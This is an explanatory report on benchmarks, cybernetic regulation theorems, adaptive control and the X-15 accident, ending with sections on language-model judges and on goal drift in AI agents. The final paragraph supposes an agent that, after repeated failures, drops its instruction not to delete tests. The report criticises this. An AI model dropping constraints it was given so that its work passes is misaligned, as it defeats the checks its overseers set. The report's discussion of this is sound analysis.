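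When a system is claimed to have an ability, he would require the benchmark to distinguish systems that have the relevant mechanism from systems that only produce the same results. To test whether a system learns while in use, he suggests, among other things, interrupting the feedback and checking whether the learning suffers. Staff at the packing house could try this by telling one copy of a sorting machine after each apple whether it was right, and giving a second copy random verdicts. If both copies improve equally, the verdicts aren't causing the improvement.

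This is a useful control, but two parts of the argument are weaker. Dupoux and colleagues' tests give the system something new to learn and measure how fast it learns, which most benchmarks don't. A language model with frozen weights can also get real-time feedback, which Kalaitzidis claims is impossible for a system with fixed weights and no internal loops. The model can run a program, read the error message and correct its next attempt, so its output affects what enters its context, which in turn changes its behaviour. Whether this counts as learning is a separate dispute, but a benchmark could measure it.

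The paper is also a theoretical argument with one worked example and no experiments. Kalaitzidis accepts that its procedure produces only candidates for a benchmark. He proposes a fair test, which is to reject the procedure if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well as benchmarks designed with it.

### Do benchmarks remove ideas that would be useful later?

Benchmarks may also affect which methods researchers have available when conditions change. Biologists use the word exaptation for a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. Some bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that ideas are reused in the same way, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive.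 Judging research mainly by benchmark scores makes that work harder to continue, and they call the resulting loss an exaptation tax.

Benchmarks can underrate a method whose tools and data are not yet well developed, as they did with neural networks. Around 2000, support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the day, and much of the field moved to them. Neural networks came to dominate only later, with more data, better training methods and graphics processors that companies had designed for other purposes. Similarly, researchers had tried neural translation by 1997, but statistical methods won the comparisons for many years because their tools were better developed.

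Methods for preserving plasticity could face the same disadvantage. Continual backpropagation, which replaces a network's least useful units during training, helped networks that had to learn one task after another. A benchmark where a network trains once and never has to learn again would measure little of that benefit.

Every idea in these examples eventually succeeded, so the examples are better evidence of delay than of loss. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the innovations that researchers never pursued. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite a finding that AI research has narrowed in theme, though they accept that computing costs and the interests of large companies contribute. None of this gives an estimate of the tax's size.

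They would keep benchmarks but suggest, among other changes, that conferences rank papers in several ways, so that a paper can be accepted for its novelty without improving a benchmark score. They also suggest that conferences choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit.

### In defence of a flawed common test

Having no benchmarks may be worse. In 1966 two leading AI researchers gave their students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the project to illustrate a period when researchers promised a great deal and their main funder, the American defence research agency DARPA, found it hard to tell whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted shared tasks with public training data and hidden test data. Lotfi and colleagues agree that the field previously had no common way to settle disputes, and that this contributed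 to its cycles of hype and disappointment.

Benchmarks also seem to be much better at ranking methods than at predicting how well they will work. Besides the recreated ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an experiment in which researchers trained six well-known methods from scratch on a different image collection, ImageNot. Each new method improved results by about as much as it had on ImageNet, which is good evidence that the field was learning something about images in general.

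However, rankings are reliable only when the test is large enough. A 2017 competition to predict outcomes for American teenagers from survey data on about 4,200 families drew 160 entries. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the test data for school grades, a different entry came first more than half the time. A ranking can help a hospital choose between two models, but it doesn't show whether the better one is safe to use.

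Critics can also examine a shared test. Verma could find the flaws in the fake-news collection because it was public and many researchers had reported scores on it. The checks took little computing time. All the experiments with the simple models took about twelve minutes on an ordinary processor, and training and testing DistilBERT took about half an hour more on a laptop.

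## What must a controller contain to cope with change?

A controller keeps some quantity within acceptable limits while conditions around it change. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature, and the staff who recalibrate a sorting machine do it for the machine's accuracy. Researchers in control theory and cybernetics (the study of self-regulating machines and organisms) call the part that responds a regulator and the quantities that must stay within limits essential variables. They have proved several theorems about what a successful regulator must have. Unlike a test of one system under one change, a theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about whether real systems do.

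### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, set out the law of requisite variety in 1956. It rests on a counting argument. Suppose a regulator faces 12 possible disturbances and has 3 possible responses, and that whenever it gives two disturbances the same response, their outcomes differ. At least one response must serve 4 or more disturbances, because 3 responses serving 3 disturbances each would cover only 9. Those 4 disturbances lead to 4 different outcomes. However cleverly the regulator chooses, it can't get below that:

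number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

The regulator would need 12 responses to hold everything to a single outcome. If 4 outcomes are acceptable, 3 responses may be enough.

The counting version treats a daily disturbance and a once-a-century one alike. Another version uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits and takes account of how often each possibility occurs. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. Under the same assumption, anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out the disturbance, so the disturbance can't carry more information than the other two together:

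H(D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), and therefore H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

With 12 equally likely disturbances and 3 equally frequent responses, the bound is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, the entropy of 4 equally likely outcomes. But if one disturbance occurs 90% of the time and the other 11 share the rest equally, H(D) is only about 0.8 bits. A regulator with a good response to the common disturbance can hold the outcome steady at least 90% of the time, although at least 4 outcomes remain possible. Similarly, a robotaxi can have an excellent average record and no good response to floods.

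In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), Ashby related the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove. This suggests that a regulator is also limited by how much information it can pass on in a given time.

Not everyone thinks the law deserves its name. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called it "a limited tautology" and argued that engineers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss other ways to design a controller. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* describes it as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Both could be right. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but whether different disturbances need different responses is an empirical question, and often they don't. A roof keeps out rain, hail and snow without responding to any of them. Principia Cybernetica's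 *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for this with an extra term, K, for buffering, which reduces the effect of disturbances without any active response:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. The law is probably most useful as a prompt to look for disturbances that get the same response but need different ones. For instance, Waymo's software could slow the car for water on a fast road when the water was deep enough to require a stop.

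### Applying the law to the San Francisco power cut

Ashby's law may also explain why Waymo's human confirmation service failed during the power cut, though this is not Waymo's own explanation.

The remote workers who confirmed whether a car should cross a dark junction were part of the regulator. "Go" and "wait" were all the responses they needed, but they couldn't answer fast enough. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the ten workers in the earlier queue example can supply at most 600 bits an hour. If the 700 requests an hour are unrelated questions, each equally likely to need a yes or a no, the workers fall at least 100 bits short every hour.

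However, one power cut had caused most of the real questions, so part of the answer was the same everywhere: the signals were out across the area, and cars should treat them as four-way stops. A single message to the fleet could have supplied that part. Waymo later adopted roughly this remedy by informing cars about regional outages, but that information can't establish whether a particular junction is clear.

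More workers would have raised the supply of answers, and fewer cars would have lowered the demand. The law alone doesn't determine how many workers would be enough, because that depends on how fast requests arrive and how much the right answers vary.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They concluded from it that a brain, to the extent that it succeeds in regulating for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

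In "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," Conant and Ashby proved a narrower claim than the title states. They judged a regulator by the entropy of the outcome, with lower being better, and showed that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Its response is therefore a function of that state, which they counted as a model.

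This is because inconsistency never lowers the entropy. Suppose a sorting machine gets 60% of apples wrong and 20% right. The remaining 20% all look alike, and the machine could get them right or wrong.

| The remaining apples | Wrong in total | Right in total | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sorted wrongly | 80% | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| Half and half | 70% | 30% | 0.88 bits |
| All sorted correctly | 60% | 40% | 0.97 bits |

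Mixing the two responses in any proportion is worse than always using the better one, unless both lead to the same outcome. In that case, mixing them does no harm but adds needless complexity.

The table also shows that the theorem's standard can favor bad outcomes. The machine that sorts most apples wrongly counts as the best, because low entropy means predictable outcomes, whether good or bad. The word "every" in the title is also wrong, because the result covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. And a regulator that always does the same thing can count as a model, because a function of the system's state can be constant. Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that critics have found the theorem's definitions of "model" and "goodness" loose.

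Some later work assumes more than Conant and Ashby's theorem proves. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-to-one match between regulator and system, but the theorem allows a regulator to respond to many system states in the same way.

### A repair that allows trivial models

Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers every good regulator by changing what counts as a model. For example, suppose a room warms by 1°C a minute with the heater on and cools by 1°C a minute with it off. A thermostat turns the heater on when the temperature falls to 19°C, turns it off at 21°C, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the room starts at 19°C with the heater on, the temperature goes to 20, 21, 20 and 19, then repeats.

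At the start of any minute, the room is at 19 or 20°C if the heater is on and at 20 or 21°C if it is off. An observer can therefore treat the "on" setting as a belief that the temperature is 19 or 20°C. This belief also updates sensibly. After a minute of heating, the temperature must be 20 or 21°C. If the sensor then signals 21°C, the thermostat switches to "off", which corresponds to the belief that the temperature is 20 or 21°C.

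The general proof works the same way. It starts from a set of acceptable combined states of the regulator and its environment that lead only to one another. For each state of the regulator, the observer lists the environment states that can occur with it. Virgo and colleagues prove that these lists always behave like beliefs that the regulator's inputs update consistently. The proof doesn't require the regulator to observe its whole environment, but it does assume that time moves in steps and that nothing happens by chance.

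A doorstop also qualifies, because it has only one state, so an observer can attribute to it one unchanging belief, that the door is somewhere acceptable. Virgo and colleagues accept this and conclude that their theorem is no reason for engineers to begin every design by building a model. They also stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, who decides the system's goal and boundary.

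The attributed model describes an environment in which the regulator already succeeds. If somebody opens a window and the room cools even with the heater on, the thermostat stops regulating, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to acquire new beliefs. Similarly, a sorting machine that works well under white lamps may "have a model" only of the packing house under white lamps.

### The internal model principle

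Francis and Wonham's internal model principle, published in 1976, is more exact. A controller can completely cancel a kind of disturbance, and keep doing so even if the equipment differs slightly from its specification, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

A simple controller shows what this means. Let d be the disturbance, u the controller's correction and y the remaining error:

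y = u + d

At each step the controller reduces u by g times y. If d is constant, each error is (1 − g) times the previous one. With g = 0.2, the error shrinks by a fifth each step and approaches zero.

If d grows by s at every step, the next error is (1 − g)y + s, which stops changing when y = s/g. With s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, the error settles at 0.5 and stays there while the growth continues. A larger g would reduce this error but would also make the controller react more strongly to faulty readings.

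The controller removes a constant disturbance because u is a running total that changes only when there is an error, which makes it a copy of the process that generates a constant. The controller has no copy of the process that generates steady growth. An engineer can supply one by adding a second running total, v, that increases by 0.01 times the error at each step, and by also subtracting v from u at each step. The table shows the remaining error.

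| Steps | Constant disturbance of 1 | Disturbance growing by 0.1 | Growing, with second total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Something similar could happen at the packing house. Suppose the customer's limit on brown skin rises each month by one percentage point of the apple's surface. If staff correct a fifth of the machine's error every month, the machine settles 5 points behind the limit. A constant error under steady drift is therefore a sign that the corrections don't account for the trend. The staff could fix this by estimating the trend and correcting in advance, but they would need to add something else to handle a seasonal cycle in the customer's taste.

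Ruffini notes that the classical principle applies to linear systems whose rules don't change over time. Engineers have extended it to some nonlinear systems under further conditions, but no version for nonlinear systems is as general. A neural network with a retraining schedule is neither linear nor fixed, so engineers can use the principle to decide what to look for in such a system, but not to prove that something is missing. The designer also has to know in advance what kind of disturbance to expect.

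### Coping with many shifts requires causal knowledge

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The proof doesn't assume linearity or any particular design.

Their agent sees some facts about its environment and makes one decision, which earns a payoff. The decision doesn't affect the environment, so the setting covers diagnosing a patient but not treating one. A shift is an outside change to one or more of the environment's variables, such as setting a storeroom to a fixed temperature, or a random mixture of such changes. The agent is told which shift has occurred but can't retrain. Its regret is how much less it earns on average than the best possible policy would, and this must stay below some limit, δ, for every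 shift in the set.

The proof treats the agent as a black box and finds the mixtures at which its decision changes. Suppose a machine decides whether to ship apples it can't inspect. Shipping a sound apple earns 1, shipping a rotten one loses 4, and discarding an apple earns nothing, so shipping pays only if the chance of rot is below 20%. Someone wants to know p, the chance of rot in a warm storeroom, but can only ask the machine what it would do. They describe a mixture in which apples come from a warm storeroom with probability q and are otherwise guaranteed sound, which makes the overall chance of rot qp. If a perfect machine switches from shipping to discarding as q passes 0.5, then 0.5p = 0.2, so p is 40%.

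If the machine's regret can be as high as 0.1, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, which would put p between about 36% and 44%. In the general theorem, too, the reconstructed model is exact when regret is zero, and its error grows in proportion to δ when regret is small. Some weak causal links may be impossible to recover. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except those where a variable's effects happen to cancel out. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make low-regret decisions.

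Suppose a machine has dealt with only one shift, a warm storeroom, and correctly discards the apples. Its decision shows only that p is above 20%. The machine could have used a crude rule such as "discard when warm", which would fail if a new apple variety kept better in the heat. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still hold some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. Their proof requires robustness to changes in every relevant variable, and no ordinary test comes close to checking that.

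The theorem is more useful in reverse. A system that lacks the causal knowledge must exceed the regret limit under at least one of the shifts. A machine that sorts apples by belt colour fails this way because it has learned nothing about why belt colour is related to rot. But the theorem doesn't identify the harmful shift or show that it is likely.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce a causal model. The data must contain enough information to identify one, and records of inputs and answers alone generally don't reveal which causes which. "Learned a model" here means that the agent's decisions, taken together, carry the same information as a causal model. This doesn't imply that the network contains a separate part that engineers could find and read.

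### Pursuing many goals

Waymo's cars change the situations they face by how they drive, so they fall outside that setting. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions affect their environment. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, each a sequence of up to n steps, must have learned how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

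The proof again relies on choices. A robot that will attempt an action 100 times might have to choose between two goals, succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to reach. If its choice changes when k is about 30, the action succeeds about 30% of the time.

The agent must reach every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability of some result, the error in the recovered value is at most:

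√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. Agents that handle long sequences of goals must therefore know more about their environment. However, Richens and colleagues prove that when agents pursue only immediate results, even perfect behaviour puts no useful limit on any of the probabilities.

Another gap is that the theorem permits large relative errors for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the permitted error is nearly 0.005, almost five times the true value. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence while treating a rare flood as impossible.

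The theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything and that the probabilities never change. It is therefore about pursuing different goals in a world that stays the same. An agent could have an excellent model of last year's roads and use it to plan a route to any destination, yet have no way to notice that the roads had changed.

### A test of Ashby's requirements on language-model judges

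Few experiments test these ideas on current AI systems. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) studies language models that check the output of other language models. Developers use these "judges" widely, and often have the model being checked revise its work in response to the judge's report, in which case the judge helps to regulate that model.

Ashby distinguished regulators that sense only the error from regulators that sense its cause, and held that the first kind can never be perfect. The better such a regulator works, the less error it has to act on. The controller with a running total has this limitation, so it can eventually remove a constant disturbance, but only after some error has occurred.

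Similarly, a judge given only an answer can detect that it reads oddly, but not that it contradicts a document the judge wasn't given. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 factual claims, with and without the source material. The judges' balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for the most expensive judge instead of the cheapest didn't make up for the missing source.

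In a second experiment, a model revised its answers after reading the judge's report, and a program scored the revisions. The figures are the share of requirements met or of correct answers.

| | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
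| No report, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report from the program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instructions, the uninformed judge's reports led the model to fix 90 failed requirements and break 331 it had already met. In a three-round run, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%. The loss on arithmetic could have been chance, and the loss on questions was about the same as when the model got no report.

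The instruction result is less surprising given that the uninformed judge hadn't seen the instructions at all. In a follow-up closer to ordinary use, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if these were in separate standing instructions, and performance still fell by 8 points. The harm recurred with a judge from another company. When that judge had the source, it improved performance on all three tasks, by 7, 16 and 6 points, so the benefit of information seems to depend on which judge receives it.

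Ashby's other requirements received less support. To test requisite variety, the team varied how much of the instructions the judge saw. Performance fell by 12 points when the judge saw none of them, rose by 4.2 when it saw 63% of the requirements, and rose by 4.8 when it saw them all. This fits the law, though it comes from one experiment. The team also varied how much information the report could carry. A bare score from 1 to 5 helped less than just telling the model to revise, but the most useful report, the program's exact list of failures, used the fewest distinct messages of any list they tried, so accuracy seemed to matter more than capacity. Telling the judge exactly what counted as success reduced its false alarms from 55% to 41% but didn't improve the final result.

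More information sometimes made judges perform worse. Judges of news summaries scored 0.769 with the original article, but only 0.618 when they also had a correct summary written by a person. They seem to have objected to accurate sentences that the human-written summary left out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check when they made them. But they openly report that, of the 81 specific predictions they tested, 32 met the standard they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. Their attempts to predict individual results from entropy and similar quantities all failed. Ashby's theory seems to have been useful for choosing which questions to ask but poor for predicting numerical results.

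The requirements in these experiments also stayed fixed while the model revised its work, so the experiments did not test whether the judge would detect that its standard was out of date. Kumar and colleagues leave that for later work, along with ultrastability, Ashby's term for a regulator's ability to reorganise itself when its essential variables go outside their limits.

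## How can a controller that learns lose its ability to adapt?

An adaptive controller revises its own rules while it works. Engineers began building them in the 1950s, mainly for autopilots, because an aircraft responds very differently to its controls at different speeds and heights. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe an early design that later methods still follow. An inner loop moves the controls, and an outer loop adjusts the numbers the inner loop uses.

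Many adaptive controllers work by estimating unknown quantities. Suppose a machine's next output is *a* times its present output plus *b* times the controller's correction, where *a* and *b* are unknown. The controller keeps an estimate of each and chooses the correction that would hit the target if both estimates were exactly right, without allowing for the chance that they are badly wrong. It then compares the result with its prediction and adjusts the estimates.

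### Perfect predictions from wrong estimates

Suppose the true output is x₁ + x₂, and the two inputs have always been equal. A controller that estimates the multipliers as 5 and −3 predicts perfectly, because 5x − 3x = 2x. Any other pair of estimates that adds up to 2 would work equally well. But if the inputs change to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the controller predicts 5 when the true output is 1.

More data of the old kind wouldn't have helped, because the controller learns from its errors and it made none. The estimates may once have been right. If the multipliers were 5 and −3, and changed to 1 and 1 while the inputs were equal, the estimates went out of date without causing a single wrong prediction.

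Engineers call the missing condition persistent excitation. It requires the inputs to keep varying enough to identify every parameter. Formally, there must be a window length T and a positive number α such that, in every window of that length and for every direction w (a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1),

sum of (w · x)² ≥ α

Here w · x means w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If w = (0.71, −0.71), it represents raising one estimate while lowering the other. When the two inputs are equal, w · x = 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₁ = 0, so the sum stays at zero however long the window is. By contrast, each input of (1, 0) adds about 0.5 to the sum. The condition must hold in every window because a brief period of varied inputs years ago can't reveal a change that happened since.

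Annaswamy and Fradkov report that persistent excitation is necessary and sufficient for the estimates to reach their true values, but that a controller can meet its targets without it. They see this as an advantage, since the controller can keep a system safe while it is still learning. But it also means that meeting the targets is poor evidence that the estimates are correct.

The controller can still learn once its inputs vary, unlike a network that has lost its plasticity. The table follows a standard rule, which makes the smallest change to the estimates that would have corrected the latest error.

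| Input | Prediction | Truth | New estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 1 and −3 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | 2 | 3 and −1 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 and −1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 and 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 and 0 |

The errors halve every two steps, so recovery is quick. But nothing could have prevented the first error, and the first update also makes the prediction for equal inputs wrong, though that prediction had always been right before.

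### Drift and bursting

Uninformative data do more damage when there are also small disturbances. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain this with an example that Anderson published in 1985. The numbers used here were added for this report. The next output is half the present output plus a correction, and the target is always 1. The controller sets the correction to q × target − p × output and must learn p and q.

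| p | q | Next output, if the output is 1 | What happens to a small deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | It disappears at once |
| 1.4 | 1.9 | 1 | It changes sign and shrinks by 10% each step |
| 1.6 | 2.1 | 1 | It changes sign and grows by 10% each step |

While the output stays at 1, all three controllers perform identically. The target and the output are then two inputs that are always equal, as in the first example, so p and q can change together without causing an error. Small disturbances gradually change them, which engineers call parameter drift. Once p passes 1.5, the next disturbance sets off growing oscillations. The oscillations make the inputs vary, so the controller learns better settings and the output settles until the drift begins again. This cycle is called bursting. The log would contain long calm periods interrupted by short, large errors, with no outside event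 large enough to explain them.

A learned setting can also drift in one direction without limit. Suppose a disturbance pushes a machine off target at a speed of 1 per second, and the controller pushes back at k times the error. The error settles at 1/k. If the controller raises k whenever there is any error, k keeps rising because 1/k never reaches zero. Performance looks excellent at first, with an error of 0.1 when k is 10 and about 0.05 when k is 19. But suppose the controller acts only ten times a second, which its designer left out of the equations. Once k passes 20, every correction overshoots by more than the deviation it was meant to remove, and the oscillations grow.

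Engineers call such omitted details unmodelled dynamics. Other examples are a slow motor and a wing that bends. By about 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, assuming the equations describing the system were complete. In 1982, Rohrs and colleagues showed that the same designs could become unstable when the equations left something out.

### The X-15 accident

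On 15 November 1967, an American X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive controller broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The three X-15 rocket planes made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. Only the third had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. A plane's control surfaces have a strong effect in dense air and very little at the edge of space, so no single gain (how strongly the controller responds) suits a whole flight. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 raised its gain until it detected oscillations at the frequencies where instability was likely to appear, then lowered it. Pilots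 generally rated the third plane at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, electrical arcing from an experiment on the wingtip disturbed the aircraft's power supply for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, but ground control repeatedly assured Adams he was in good shape. The aircraft turned slowly sideways and entered a spin at nearly five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin upside down, in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as far and as fast as they could move. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft began to break up.

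Barshi and colleagues conclude that these oscillations destroyed the aircraft, and note that engineers already knew the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. But they trace the start of the accident to the electrical fault, and they think Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear warnings. Switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillations, but Adams seems to have forgotten to do so when he took manual control.

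Dydek and colleagues attribute more of the accident to the controller. They had no recorded flight data, so they simulated the fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off course and dived, and the MH-96's adjustments couldn't prevent it. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault, and they conclude that it would have completed every X-15 flight safely. One assumed fault is far too little evidence for that conclusion, and the simulation failed to reproduce some of the reported events, including the recovery from the spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data, so this NASA account of the sequence is probably more reliable.

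The accident resembles the example of the rising gain. The MH-96 raised its gain when there was no oscillation, which improved the handling on ordinary flights but kept the aircraft near the point where oscillations begin. The accident isn't an example of bursting in Anderson's sense, because the MH-96 adjusted its gain directly and did not estimate the aircraft's parameters.

### Remedies and their costs

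A controller can stop drift by freezing its estimates whenever errors are small. In the rising-gain example, a controller that ignores errors below 0.1 stops raising k at 10, well short of the danger at 20. The designer must choose the threshold well, because k climbs to 25 if the controller ignores only errors below 0.04. Freezing also leaves small but real errors uncorrected, and it doesn't correct estimates of 5 and −3, which cause no error until the inputs differ.

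Engineers can instead add a term to the learning rule that constantly pulls the estimates back towards safe values. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare this to regularisation in machine learning, which includes the penalty on large weights that helped networks keep their plasticity. Suppose k rises at a rate equal to the squared error and falls at a rate of 0.001 × k. It then settles at 10, where both rates are 0.01. But the pull acts on good estimates as well as bad ones, so if the disturbance stops for a long time, k sinks towards zero and the controller is weak when the disturbance returns. Confining the estimates to a fixed range avoids this decay, but the controller can't adapt to any change that requires values outside the range.

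Freezing and pulling back both restrain the controller without giving it new information. Engineers can supply some with a probing signal, which is a deliberate variation in the inputs. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a proof that, for one class of controllers, the estimates can't grow without limit if the inputs vary enough relative to the largest disturbance. But this means engineers must disturb the system they are trying to keep steady, and disturb it more when conditions are rougher. The packing house could easily probe by putting some good apples on the grey belt, which would break the link between belt colour and quality, but an airline could hardly disturb a flight with passengers on board.

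In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum proposed dual control, in which the controller weighs acting well now against learning something for later. Suppose the output is b times the controller's setting, and b is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If today's target is 0, a setting of 0 hits it exactly but reveals nothing about b. If tomorrow's target is 6 and b is still unknown, the best setting is 2.4, with an average squared error of 7.2.

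If the sensor is too coarse for a smaller test, the controller could test a setting of 0.5 today. The output would be 0.5 or 1.5, for an average squared error of 1.25. The result would reveal b, so tomorrow's error would be zero. If the target either changes or stays at 0, the test is worth making when the chance of a change exceeds 1.25/7.2, or about 17%. An ordinary adaptive controller acts as if its estimate were true, so it would choose 0 regardless of that chance.

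Dual control requires probabilities for the unknown parameters and for future demands, which people often lack when conditions are about to change. In realistic problems, the controller would also have to compare an enormous number of possible sequences of actions and results. Annaswamy and Fradkov call balancing probing and caution a huge challenge and the grand goal of their field. Even a perfect calculation can leave a controller unprepared. If the chance of a new target really is 10%, the controller should skip the test, and one time in ten it will face the new target without knowing b.

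### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby, who formulated the law of requisite variety, built a machine in 1948 that adapted without estimating anything. His homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled an electric current to the others. In the fast loop, the magnets moved one another through these currents and, with suitable settings, came to rest near the centre. Each magnet's position was an essential variable. If a magnet swung too far, a slower loop switched that unit's settings to another of 25 combinations that Ashby had taken from random numbers. The switching continued until all four magnets settled. The four units together had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible arrangements.

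Ashby called this two-loop design ultrastability. Šekrst (2026) applies the idea to fungi in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* and stresses that it doesn't depend on what a system is made of.

A random search can take a long time. Suppose each new arrangement has an independent 50% chance of steadying each of ten essential variables, and failing to steady even one changes all the settings. The search then needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts on average. Each failed attempt also pushes at least one variable past its limit. That didn't harm the homeostat, but the X-15 broke up 17 seconds after its oscillations began. The slow loop also starts only after an essential variable has left its limits, so it wouldn't replace the estimates 5 and −3 while they still predicted perfectly.

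### The viability kernel

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin defined the viability kernel as the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps a system within its limits indefinitely. A system outside the kernel may still be within its limits, but no course of action will keep it there indefinitely. The viability kernel is different from Lukas's "viability gap", which compares the amount of training data with the amount a field needs.

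Suppose a deviation doubles every minute, a controller can then reduce it by at most 1, and it must stay between −3 and 3. From a deviation of 1, the controller can hold the system steady indefinitely, because 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. From 1.2, the deviation grows to 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and then 4.2, even with the largest correction every minute. The viability kernel therefore runs only from −1 to 1. An alarm set at 3 would go off in the fourth minute, although the controller could not have prevented the breach even at the start.

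The kernel can also shrink while the readings stay the same. If wear reduces the greatest possible correction to 0.5, the kernel runs only from −0.5 to 0.5. A deviation of 0.8 that was safe before now leads to failure, but an inspector would read 0.8 both times. Barshi and colleagues make this kind of judgement when they say the X-15 was very likely recoverable at the time of the early warnings.

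Calculating the kernel requires knowing how the system behaves. In this example, the kernel's edge is the greatest correction divided by (growth factor − 1). A controller that estimated the growth factor as 1.5 when it was actually 2 would put the edge at 2 instead of 1, and would wrongly treat every deviation between 1 and 2 as safe.

### From control theory to AI agents

Mathematical guarantees from adaptive control don't extend easily to modern AI. Control engineers have used neural networks since the late 1980s, but Annaswamy and Fradkov note that most of their proofs cover only controllers that adjust the network's last layer. Very few cover a network whose hidden layers also change, as they do when developers retrain a model. Ullrich and colleagues want to define stability, robustness and sensitivity for AI systems in general. They point out that AI researchers often use "stability"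 for a model whose performance survives a shift in the data, while control engineers use it for the behaviour of a system over time. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether the definitions would prevent failures.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies ultrastability to language-model agents that work through thousands of steps. These agents can suffer from goal drift, in which the original instructions lose influence as intermediate results and error messages fill the context. The paper proposes a fast loop that repeats the instructions from time to time and checks whether the agent is straying, and a slow loop that revises the goal or asks a person if these corrections keep failing. Because documentation goes out of date, the paper also recommends that agents try small exploratory actions before consequential ones, which is similar to using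 a probing signal.

The paper argues by analogy with Ashby's machine, but its slow loop can change the limits on the essential variables. Ashby's slow loop changed the machine's settings and left those limits fixed. Under the paper's proposal, an agent told to repair a program without deleting any tests could "adapt" to repeated failure by dropping that condition. Asking a person would avoid this problem, so it seems much safer than letting the agent revise its own goal.

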